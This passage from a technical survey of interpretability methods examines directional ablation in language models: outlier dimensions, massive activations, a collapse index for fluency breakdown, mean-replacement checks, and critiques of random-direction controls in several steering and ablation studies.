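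Adding a random vector of matched norm is probably too mild a control for a large removal, because it changes the state's angle and length differently. Removing half of a state's squared length moves it by 0.71 of its length, turns it by 45 degrees and leaves it 0.71 times as long. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same size turns the state by only 35 degrees and makes it 1.22 times as long. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, smaller turns did less harm, and after a large turn, longer states were also harmed less. Removing a random subspace that holds the same share of the squared length would match both the angle and the length.

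## Directions whose removal breaks all text

Language models depend heavily on a few directions, whatever the text is about. Removing one can break the output without revealing anything about a particular concept, and ablating random directions as a control will almost never expose this problem.

Some of these directions run along a single coordinate of the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus describe trained models whose coordinates differ widely in scale, although in principle no coordinate should be special. Researchers at Anthropic had already ruled out several possible causes, which left Adam, a common training algorithm, as the remaining candidate. Adam normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

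### Outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that disabling two or three coordinates can break BERT. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers, with looser limits for two of the models. Setting both to zero in every layer makes the coordinate zero in each layer's output, which is directional ablation along a coordinate axis.

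As a control, they zeroed the same number of other coordinates, chosen at random, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. The table shows perplexities, converted from their cross-entropies for hidden words in Wikipedia text.

| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Intact | Random coordinates | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 19 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 25 |
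| BERT-base | 2 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 93 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 242 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 1,012 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 2,566 |

Given a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six words hidden, RoBERTa restored four and chose plausible alternatives for the other two. It did about as well with two random coordinates removed. With the two outlier dimensions removed, it replaced "released" with "never" and "action" with "dinner", and garbled words that were not hidden.

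The damage depends on the position of the zeroed weights as well as their size. In BERT-base, zeroing the 24 largest scaling factors in the whole model, together with their biases, raised the cross-entropy from 2.30 to 2.74. Zeroing the two outlier dimensions, which changes the same number of weights, raised it to 4.53. Position matters because the same coordinate stands out in layer after layer. Kovaleva and colleagues found that zeroing the outliers only in the last layer did little harm, and that the harm grew as they included earlier layers.

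They also removed the outliers from BERT-base models already trained on particular language tasks, and scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points. When they removed the outliers before training, scores were only 0.7 to 2.9 points below those of models trained intact. The tasks therefore needed little information that only these coordinates could carry, and most of the damage came from removing coordinates that the existing weights depended on.

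Disabling one coordinate did less damage in GPT-2 Large, raising its cross-entropy only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. All these experiments set coordinates to zero, so they don't show whether the models depend on the coordinates varying or only on their keeping their usual values.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, tested this for a more extreme phenomenon, massive activations. A massive activation is a single number in one token's state whose size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Unlike outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens, massive activations occur at very few. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B has only two massive activations, both at the first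 token.

They changed these numbers once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue normally. The accuracy figures are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model and edit | Values changed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, intact | 0 | 5.47 | 68.95 |
| Set to zero | 4 | infinite | 36.75 |
| Set to their averages | 4 | 5.47 | 68.94 |
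| LLaMA2-13B, intact | 0 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | 2 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their averages | 2 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Zeroing an equal number of medium-sized values did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their averages did no harm either, because they hardly vary. The largest value in LLaMA2-13B averages about −1,278 across texts, with a standard deviation of only 15. It therefore carries almost no information about the text, even though the model depends on it.

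These edits are smaller than a directional ablation, which would zero a coordinate at every token. Ablating either coordinate would include these edits, so it should do at least comparable damage. Ablating a random direction barely changes the massive values. In a stream 4,096 wide, it reduces a massive value of 2,622 by an average of 2,622/4,096, or about 0.6.

### Why a constant matters to attention

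An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it can read, even when none of them is useful. Many heads put the attention they don't need on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the tokens with massive activations receive most of the attention. These tokens pass on nearly the same values whatever the text, so they act as a constant term in the head's output.

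*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. One or two early blocks write the massive values into the residual stream, where they stay until late blocks cancel them with values of the opposite sign. Between those blocks, RMSNorm makes the affected tokens look alike. The four massive values in LLaMA2-7B have magnitudes of about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, which fit two tokens with nearly the same ratio between their two massive coordinates. When RMSNorm rescales both tokens to a length of √4,096, or 64, these coordinates become 55.1 and 32.5 in the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 in the second, and all the other coordinates shrink almost to zero.

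Zeroing the massive values would cause RMSNorm to scale the small remaining ones up to normal size. The attention heads would then receive what looks like an ordinary token instead of the fixed signal they rely on, and would probably spread their excess attention over words irrelevant to the prediction. This can affect every later token, although the edit changes only one or two.

A small component along one direction can trigger a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the responsible feed-forward block roughly squares the component of the normalised state along this trigger direction and multiplies it by a very large factor. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a single fixed coordinate in the block's input controls whether massive activations appear. Removing the trigger direction just before the block should therefore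 prevent massive activations from forming. Nobody seems to have tested this on generated text, but it suggests that removing a direction isn't necessarily harmless just because it has a small share of the energy at one layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction, so the same removal may have very different effects just before and just after that layer.

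Models do not have to work this way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters from scratch, and found that normalising each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8, and attention sinks remained about as common. However, extra normalisation does not always prevent large activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports activations above 65,536 in Gemma-3 and attributes them to interactions between its successive normalisation steps. Values that large become infinite in a common 16-bit number format, so a researcher who runs Gemma-3 in that format may see failures that ablation did not cause.

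### A constant push towards common words

Massive activations have usually disappeared by the last layer, where a different set of outliers directly affects the predicted word. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for last-layer coordinates that are extreme for at least half of all inputs. They had eight models predict the next token after 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, first with the models intact, then with these coordinates set to zero, and finally with all the remaining coordinates set to zero instead.

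| Model | Outlier coordinates | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) | Different tokens predicted, intact | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
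| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. In the first five models, the outliers add a nearly constant push towards frequent tokens such as "the" and "in". In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers add about 5 to the score of "the" even where the model predicts "States", and the other 5,084 coordinates have to outweigh them. Removing the push makes the predictions more varied, because common words lose that added score. When only the push remains, the models predict little besides common words.

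Removing a direction can damage predictions without making them repetitive, and the effect depends on the model. In Stable LM, zeroing the outliers cut the number of different predictions by more than three quarters. In OPT and Gemma, zeroing them had little effect on accuracy, probably because the outliers' contributions to the token scores cancel out. BERT may differ from these models. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the size of BERT's outliers to the frequency of the token it is reading. Macocco and colleagues note that in the same study, BERT predicted more frequent words after losing its outliers, the opposite of their own result.

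### What removal does to the token scores

Outlier coordinates are a special case of the common component, which can point in any direction. Dang and Ngo found that, in the last layer of three chat models, the average state for everyday instructions had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average of all the states they collected, which included states from a second kind of prompt. The ten largest coordinates accounted for 88 percent of the average state's squared length in Gemma-2-9B, but only 35 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The common component also differs from the direction along which states vary most. The cosine between the two was only 0.11 to 0.22.

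For a removal after the last layer, Dang and Ngo derive the effect on the output exactly. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix W still act on the state there. With RMSNorm, the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary are

z(h) = √d · WGh / ‖h‖

where G is a diagonal matrix of learned scaling factors. Let c be the cosine between the state h and the removed direction u, and let f(u) = WGu be the direction's own pattern of scores over the vocabulary. The ablated state is h' = h − c‖h‖u. Since W and G are linear, WGh' equals WGh − c‖h‖f(u). The new state has length ‖h‖√(1 − c²), and dividing by it gives

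z(h') = [ z(h) − √d · c · f(u) ] / √(1 − c²)

The factor 1/√(1 − c²) is positive, so it never changes which token has the highest score. Under greedy decoding, removing u therefore has the same effect as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by c, to the scores, and only c depends on the text. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited reply for 96.1 percent of prompts across eight models. It holds only for one direction at this place, because an edit at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear attention and feed-forward blocks.

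Whether the added vector matters depends on how it compares with the differences between the model's own scores. Dang and Ngo define a collapse index,

β = √d · |c| · σ(f(u)) / σ(z(h))

where σ is the standard deviation over the vocabulary. The scores z(h) are themselves √d times the pattern f(ĥ) of the state's own direction ĥ = h/‖h‖, so √d cancels:

β = |c| · σ(f(u)) / σ(f(ĥ))

The index is the absolute value of the cosine times the ratio of the two directions' spreads over the vocabulary. Suppose the spreads are equal. A random direction at d = 4,096 then gives an index of about 0.016. If single states have a cosine of about 0.9 with the common component, a direction along that component gives an index of about 0.9, and the added vector is nearly 60 times as large as for the random direction.

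The value 0.9 does not fit every model. Averages resemble each other more than single states do, so the cosines of 0.83 to 0.99 overstate how tightly the states cluster. Other measurements by Dang and Ngo allow a rough estimate for single states. A fixed direction's average cosine with the everyday states equals its overlap with their common component times the states' average cosine with that component. Dividing the direction's average cosine by its overlap gives the states' average cosine with the common component, which is about 0.93 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.

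### From a fixed shift to repetition

Suppose a model is about to write "the", "river" and "noon" at three successive positions. Each word scores 6 at its own position, and "here" scores 0 at all three. If a removal adds 9 to "here" every time and little to the other words, the model writes "here here here". A shift 60 times smaller would add only 0.15 and leave the text unchanged. The repetition reinforces itself once it starts, and it requires a multiplier c that keeps its sign and stays large from token to token, as it does when u overlaps with the common component.

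A partial overlap can be worse than a complete one. Suppose that a state has length 100 and lies entirely along the common component m, and that the removed direction is u = 0.6m + 0.8v, where v is perpendicular to m. The state's component along u is 60, so the removal leaves

100m − 60(0.6m + 0.8v) = 64m − 48v

The removal gives the state a component of −48 along v, where it had none before, and normalisation scales this to −60. Nearly every state contains m, so nearly every state gets the same shift. If v strongly favours or suppresses certain tokens, the removal acts like steering with a large fixed vector. Removing m itself would cause no such shift. It would leave only the part of the state that varies with the text, which fits the more varied predictions that Macocco and colleagues observed in most models.

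The index does not capture this difference because it compares only the sizes of the shift and the scores. For a direction exactly along m, the shift cancels a constant already in the scores, so the output may not be repetitive even when the index is near 1. In the base Gemma-2-9B model, zeroing the six outlier coordinates barely lowered accuracy. In the chat model, however, removing one direction with an overlap of 0.47 with the common component made half of the outputs degenerate under the compression test. One explanation is that the common component makes the removal large, while the rest of the direction determines which tokens become more likely.

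Dang and Ngo computed the index for 144 combinations of model, direction and sample of prompts. It exceeded 1 in six of them, averaging 1.03, and all six involved this kind of direction in Gemma-2-9B. In the other 138 it was at most 0.90, and on average only 0.6 percent of outputs were degenerate. They also tried a random direction in three models, including Gemma-2-9B, and found no degenerate outputs.

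This is good evidence that an index well below 1 is safe at the last layer, but the exact threshold comes from a single model and is probably not sharp. When Dang and Ngo removed three quarters of the component in Gemma-2-9B, the index was about 0.77 and 20 percent of the outputs were degenerate. When they removed half, 1 percent were degenerate. The index cannot exceed 1 if the direction and the states have equal spreads. In Gemma-2-9B the average cosine was 0.68 on the prompts in question, so the direction's spread must have been about 1.5 times that of the states.

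### Checking whether a removal deletes a constant

The first check measures how much the chosen direction, u, overlaps with the common component. A researcher collects states from varied text unrelated to the behaviour, rescales them to equal length, averages them and takes the cosine between that average and u. Without rescaling, a first token with massive activations could outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, a random direction typically has a cosine of 0.017 with the average, so the overlap of 0.47 is 28 times the chance level. The common component changes from layer to layer, so the measurement has to cover every layer the ablation edits.

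A low overlap doesn't rule out every constant that the model needs, because the average can miss a massive activation at one token and doesn't identify the trigger directions that produce such activations later. The second check is therefore to generate text on unrelated prompts twice, once with the component along u set to zero, which removes any constant, and once with it set to its average, which keeps the constant.

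If zeroing the component along u breaks the text but replacing it with its mean does not, the model needed a constant along u, and the collapse is not evidence about the proposed concept. If a behaviour also disappears under zeroing but returns under mean replacement, the missing constant probably explains that too. A behaviour that stays absent under mean replacement while the text remains fluent is better evidence, because mean replacement removes only what varies along u. If both edits break the text, the model depends on that variation. The variation may carry something as basic as which word comes next, so this collapse is not evidence for the proposed concept either.

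The average must be taken over the right tokens. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest massive activation has a magnitude of about 1,264 and occurs only at the first token, so that coordinate averages roughly 13 over a text of 100 tokens. Replacing 1,264 with 13 is almost the same as zeroing it, so mean replacement would also break the text and the result of the check would be wrong. Sun, Chen and colleagues avoided this by averaging each massive activation separately. Leaving the first token out of both edits would also work in this model, but LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at a later token too.

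The average also has to come from the right prompts. Caples and Neuhaus prefer mean replacement for tracing how a model solves a task because it preserves whatever is the same in every example. In a test on Python code, for instance, it preserves a feature that marks text as Python. But if every prompt behind the average shows the behaviour under study, mean replacement restores the behaviour's usual signal, and a direction that controls the behaviour will seem to do nothing.

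## Removing one direction or a few features in recent chat models

Removing most directions does not break text the way removing outlier coordinates or the common component can. In several experiments from 2026, researchers removed a single direction or a few dozen features from chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saw little sign of fluency collapse after either the targeted removal or the random control. In the BERT experiments, removing hundreds of random directions could do too much damage for the control to be informative. A control that removes only one random direction may be uninformative for the opposite reason, since it may leave a behaviour unchanged simply because it barely affects the model.

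### Checking that the control changed the output

In Jalal-Kamali's experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, removing the fitted direction more than halved the number of clarifying questions in both runs, while removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. A programming error that stopped the random removal from running could produce the same result as the random control. That is unlikely here because the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies changed, and under greedy decoding an unedited model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, apart from rare rounding differences.

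The number of changed replies is a poor measure of how strongly the control acted, because a reply counts as changed if even one token differs. If each token had an independent 1 percent chance of changing, 87 percent of 200-token replies would change, which is close to the observed share. The fitted direction changed all 50 replies in both runs, which would be unsurprising if each token's chance of changing were above about 2 percent. The fitted direction may therefore have disturbed the model slightly more than the random direction or many times more.

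The position of the first changed token would be more informative. A linear classifier used the model's state before the first word to predict whether the model was about to ask a question, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. Whether the model asks a question thus seems to be determined early, and a control that changes only later words hardly tests it.

Jalal-Kamali compared the replies with McNemar's exact test, which uses only the prompts whose label changed. If b prompts changed one way and a smaller number c changed the other way, the test asks how often fair coin tosses would be at least this lopsided:

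p = 2 Σᵢ₌₀ᶜ C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. In the first run, removing the fitted direction eliminated 14 clarifying questions and created 2, which gives p = 0.004. In the second run, it eliminated 18 and created none, so p = 2/2¹⁸, or 0.0000076. Removing the random direction changed four labels in the first run and none in the second. Without any edit, 2 of 50 labels differed between replies from the hosted model and replies that Jalal-Kamali generated locally. Removing the random direction therefore changed the labels about as little as generating the replies again did.

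These tests compare the fitted removal with the intact model, but showing that the effect is specific to the direction requires comparing it with the random removal, which the published counts allow. In the second run, the random removal changed no labels, so the result is again 18 to 0. In the first run, the split is between 11 to 1 and 15 to 5, depending on whether the two removals changed the same prompts, with p between 0.006 and 0.04. The direction-specific effect is clear in the second run and more modestly supported in the first.

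Some random-direction controls are too weak. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two aspects of empathy in replies from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B: Recognition (showing an understanding of what the other person is going through) and Resonance (responding with warmth). Jisun first scaled each steering push to how much the model's states vary along the direction. This made the random pushes shorter than the empathy pushes, and they barely changed the replies. The similarity between steered and unsteered replies, where 1 means the same text, was 0.94 to 0.98 for random directions and 0.78 to 0.83 for Recognition.

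When Jisun made the random pushes as long as the Recognition pushes, the similarity for random directions fell to between 0.79 and 0.84, about the same as for Recognition, so most of the rewriting came from the length of the push rather than its direction. The replies stayed coherent. The effect of Resonance on warmth, however, did depend on direction. In Qwen, Resonance raised a classifier's warmth score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, while 12 random directions of matched length raised it by an average of 0.016.

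### Removing an unrelated concept

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested removing an unrelated concept as well as a random direction. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a chat model trained mainly on Italian and English text, using 25 facts and five ways of wording a false claim about each. The model went along with the falsehood in 29 of 125 answers. In 18 of these, the question presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France.

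In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the correct word could still be read from the model's internal states. Davide and Collovà read these states with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a state at one layer would affect each word's output score, and which gives a direction for each word at every layer. They removed the false word's direction from every token's state, at layers between 61 and 94 percent of the way through the model, and generated the 25 answers again. This edit is much smaller than removing the directions of ten words at once.

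| Direction removed | Answers changed, of 25 | Corrected | Partly corrected | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Random | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 | 0 | not rated | not rated |
| Correct word | 12 | 0 | not rated | not rated |

Two people rated the answers in the first two rows without knowing which direction was missing. For the other two rows, Davide and Collovà used an automatic search for the correct answer. The search tends to overcount corrections, so the zeros are credible, but nobody checked whether these answers had become worse. The McNemar comparison between the false word and the random direction is 11 to 0 (p = 0.00098). This p-value is slightly too low because some facts appear in more than one of the 25 prompts, so the answers are not fully independent.

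The random direction changed seven answers, a much smaller effect than the false word's direction had. Davide and Collovà describe the two direction vectors as having equal norm, but that does not make the two removals equal in size.

Removing the direction for an unrelated word is an even milder control. It changed only three answers, probably because the states have little component along the direction of a word that is unrelated to the question. This control shows that the lens's directions are not disruptive in general, but it does not test the effect of removing an equal amount of another concept.

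Removing the correct word's direction changed 12 answers. Davide and Collovà conclude that removing the false word's direction does not work merely by disturbing the model more. This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because 12 is only about half of 22. More importantly, removing the correct word's direction makes that word harder to produce, so this control was unlikely to correct any answers, however much it disturbed the model. A better test would remove the direction of another concept that is active in the same question but is neither the correct answer nor the false one.

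They also removed the direction of a linear classifier that separated true from false statements with 77 percent accuracy. This corrected no answers, so a direction can carry information about truth that a classifier can read, even if removing it doesn't have the same effect as removing the false word's direction.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the removals are precise. On 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, removing the correct word's direction eliminated the correct answer in 99 cases, compared with 3 for a random direction. The rest of the sentence usually stayed intact. In a sentence about who painted the *Mona Lisa*, for example, the model wrote "Italian painter" in place of the artist's name. General damage would probably have disrupted the rest of the sentence too.

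In the main experiment, removing the false word's direction made three answers worse, which an automatic judge might have missed. Davide and Collovà first used a language model as one of the two raters, but in 50 judgements it never labelled an answer as degraded. They replaced it with a second person, and the two people agreed on whether the removal had corrected the answer in 84 percent of the target answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68).

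### A floor of five random removals

Jisun also removed each empathy direction at every layer and token position, and compared the results with a floor made from five random removals. For each prompt i, the floor is the average score of the five replies, and the effect is

Dᵢ = sᵢ − (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + rᵢ₃ + rᵢ₄ + rᵢ₅)/5

where sᵢ is the score after the targeted removal and rᵢⱼ is the score after random removal j. Any change that random removals typically cause on that prompt cancels out, and averaging makes the result depend less on one unusual draw. To test the average effect, Jisun flipped the signs of the Dᵢ at random 10,000 times and counted how often the result was as extreme. The test measures variation between prompts and treats the five directions as given, so how many random draws such a floor needs is a separate question.

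The random directions were new at each layer, while the empathy direction was the same throughout. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 wide, so the random removals together remove about 1.2 percent of a state's squared length if the layers write nothing back. Removing one fixed random direction would remove 0.03 percent. The random baseline is therefore a somewhat stronger intervention than removing a fixed random direction, but still a mild one.

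Only one of the directions, Recognition in Gemma, had a clear effect. Removing it lowered the rating for understanding, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the floor, over 50 prompts. The drop was 0.53 points in an earlier run with 15 prompts. Jisun found no effect in Llama or Qwen, but tested only 15 prompts per direction, which was enough to detect only changes of about one point or more. A drop like Gemma's could easily have gone unnoticed.

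Gemma's replies had also become shorter, averaging 66 words after the targeted removal and 100 after the random ones. GPT-4o gave longer replies higher ratings, by about 0.0067 points per word, so a reply 34 words shorter would lose about 0.23 points for its length alone. To separate the two influences, Jisun fitted the model

score = a × removal + b × words + prompt level

where "removal" is 1 for the targeted direction and 0 for a random one, and each prompt has its own level. The coefficient a is the drop that remains at equal length. It shrank from −0.40 to −0.17 after adjustment for length, and to −0.13 when each prompt also had its own level. The final 95 percent interval runs from −0.35 to 0.08, so the judge's ratings no longer give clear evidence of an effect beyond length.

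A separate classifier, trained on replies that people had labelled for empathy, reads at most the first 64 tokens and did not give higher scores to longer replies. Its score for understanding fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the same adjustment, the change was −0.19 instead of −0.20, with an interval from −0.35 to −0.03. The classifier is crude, since it never predicted the middle of its three levels in 617 test examples. But the drop is about as large as the normal difference between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, so it is large enough for the classifier to detect.

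The random floor could not have revealed the problem with length, because shortening is itself a direction-specific effect, and random removals did not shorten the replies in the same way. If removing a direction makes a model write less, any score that rewards length will fall, and the drop will look direction-specific in every comparison with random directions, even if the direction has nothing to do with empathy. But adjusting for length will also remove part of the real effect if the removal makes Gemma less understanding and it writes less as a result.

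Broken text can also distort comparisons between two meaningful directions. In one steering comparison on Gemma, the Resonance direction seemed to raise the warmth score by 0.35 more than the Recognition direction did. But at that strength the Recognition replies had collapsed, and only 13 percent of their tokens were distinct, compared with about 80 percent in coherent replies. When Jisun halved the Recognition steering strength so that the replies stayed coherent, the difference was −0.01.

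### Comparing features that are equally active

Researchers can also remove sparse-autoencoder features. If a feature has direction w and its activation at the current token is f, zeroing it gives

h' = h − f w

Zeroing a feature differs from directional ablation, which removes the state's entire component along the feature's direction. Suppose w and v are unit feature directions with a dot product of 0.3, and h = 4w + 2v. The state's component along w is 4.6. Zeroing the first feature subtracts 4w and leaves 2v, which still has a component of 0.6 along w. Directional ablation subtracts 4.6w, leaving no component along w. If the first feature is inactive, zeroing it does nothing, but directional ablation still removes 0.6w.

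Most features are inactive at any given token, so zeroing features chosen at random would often change nothing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) therefore used a form of usage-matched control, choosing control features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones under study.

Researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with features unrelated to the question and looked for replies that recovered partway through. In one example, they asked the model how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. No such restarts occurred in 7,892 unsteered replies from several models.

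To find features involved in these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired the same replies with their own questions and with the wrong ones. They selected 26 features that responded differently in the two cases and zeroed them during steering. As a control, they zeroed three random sets of 26 features, using the same prompts and random seeds. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates and numbers of replies.

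| Features zeroed | Replies | Restarted | Restarted and improved | 95 percent interval | First attempt, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.3 to 4.3% | 26.3 |
| 26 selected features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.3 to 3.3% | 27.4 |
| Three matched random sets, pooled | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% | 3.9 to 4.5% | 27.1 |

Zeroing the selected features reduced successful self-correction by 1.0 percentage point (interval 0.3 to 1.7), from about 185 replies to 137. The rate was 1.4 points lower than with the matched sets (interval 0.8 to 2.0). The slight increase after random removal could be chance, since its interval includes zero (−0.2 to 1.0). These calculations treat the replies as independent, but they all come from the same 38 questions, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

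Pooling the random sets also hides how much they differ from one another. An average of 4.2 percent could come from rates of 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 percent, which would make the selected features look exceptional. It could also come from rates of 3.0, 4.2 and 5.4 percent, in which case one random set would have come close to the selected features. The pooled interval accounts for chance differences between replies but not for differences between sets.

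The matching may also have been too lenient, because McKenzie and colleagues matched the random features to the selected ones by their activity in replies without steering. Once a steered reply had gone off topic, the selected features were 4.4 times as active as in replies that needed no correction. If the random features did not become similarly more active, the control removed less activity than the targeted ablation in the off-topic passages, which matter most. A stricter control would match activity in those passages.

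A smaller test used 20 new questions, to check that the result did not depend on the questions McKenzie and colleagues had used to find the features. The rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or from 12 replies to 9 out of just under 240 per condition. This drop is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

Neither removal lowered the average first-attempt score of the steered replies. This is a limited test of general damage, though, because steering had already lowered the scores to about 26, compared with around 90 without steering. McKenzie and colleagues also used a repetition penalty, which can hide loops. Running the same removals without steering or a penalty would test more directly whether they harm ordinary text.

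### Random vectors with visible effects

Removing a single feature is often too weak a test. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, removing a feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to involve it. Several features may carry parts of the same information, and the model can recover it from other tokens. The study therefore added features instead of removing them, to find which ones affect how Gemma-3-4B-IT speaks as an assistant, as an assigned character or in a story. Its random control shows how easily a vector with no intended meaning can produce a visible effect.

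The researchers tested 50 isotropic random directions per layer. They scaled each direction to the peak activation of a real feature, then added or subtracted twice that amount at every token. Of the 12 test prompts, four asked about the assistant's identity, four assigned it a character and four asked for a story. The researchers collected three replies per prompt for each sign, which gave 72 replies per direction, in six groups of 12.

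A judge model compared these replies with unsteered ones and described the most coherent change it could find. A direction passed the gate if the judge marked its effect in at least 10 of the 12 replies in at least two groups. The researchers then sorted the passing directions by kind of effect. They called a direction indistinct if it had no clear, consistent effect across at least four groups.

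| Layer, of 34 | Random directions that passed | Indistinct, random | Indistinct, real features | Assistant effects, random | Assistant effects, real features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 of 50 (72%) | 69% | 26% | 0 of 36 | 8 of 108 |
| 17 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 77% | 26% | 0 of 30 | 5 of 225 |
| 22 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 85% | 21% | 0 of 20 | 2 of 196 |

More than half of the random directions passed the gate, so passing shows that a vector changes the text recognisably, but not that it represents a concept. Fewer passed at the later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remained to amplify the disturbance. The judge generally agreed with a human reader about which replies showed an effect, although about 10 percent of its positive marks were wrong. Its task was to look for a change, so running it on two sets of unsteered replies would show how often it reports one when there is none.

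Some random directions had describable effects, such as making the text more melancholic or introducing the idea of burdens. But none made an assigned character offer help like an assistant, admit to being an AI, or step out of the role to comment on how to play it. Certain real features did have these effects, which the study calls assistant-inducing. Subtracting a random direction also never replaced vivid storytelling with the assistant's voice, whereas subtracting some real narrative features did.

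The absence of assistant effects among the random directions is weaker evidence than it first appears, because these effects are also rare among real features. If random directions produced them at the same rates as the real features in the table, there would be about 2.7 cases among the 36 directions at layer 9, 0.7 among the 30 at layer 17 and 0.2 among the 20 at layer 22. The chance of finding none at any of the three layers would then be about 3 percent. Most of the evidence comes from layer 9, since finding none at either of the later layers would be unsurprising.

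Isotropic directions are also a mild control, as the GPT-2 experiments showed. *Many Are My Names* instead used 40 random autoencoder features in a separate measurement of how far steering moved the model's state along an axis from its usual assistant voice towards an assigned character. A feature can move the state along this axis just because its direction overlaps with the axis. The researchers therefore used the random features to predict movement from overlap, and counted only the movement beyond that prediction. At the layers where each narrative feature had its greatest effect, this excess was 1.0 to 3.7 times the spread among the random features. The strongest narrative features clearly stand out from the random ones, but the weakest fall within their range.

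## Removing the concepts a model is ready to put into words

An ablation can also remove different directions at each token, depending on what is active there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from Anthropic, and measured the effect on fourteen tasks. They interpret the removed directions as a shared working memory, by analogy with global workspace theory, which describes conscious access in the human brain. The ablations can be judged without accepting this analogy.

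### One direction for every token

The directions come from the Jacobian lens, which Davide and Collovà also used on Minerva. For each layer ℓ, a matrix records how small changes to the state at position t shift the final-layer states at that position and later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 text samples:

J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

A token's lens direction is Jᵀw, where w is the token's row in the output matrix. A small push along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

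A token's direction can be active even if the model never writes the token. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6.

Each token in the vocabulary has a lens direction, and there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so removing every lens direction could delete the whole state. But at a typical position only about 25 lens directions are active above chance, and only in layers between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the model. These active directions explain at most 10 percent of the variance of the states, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

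### Removing ten directions at a time

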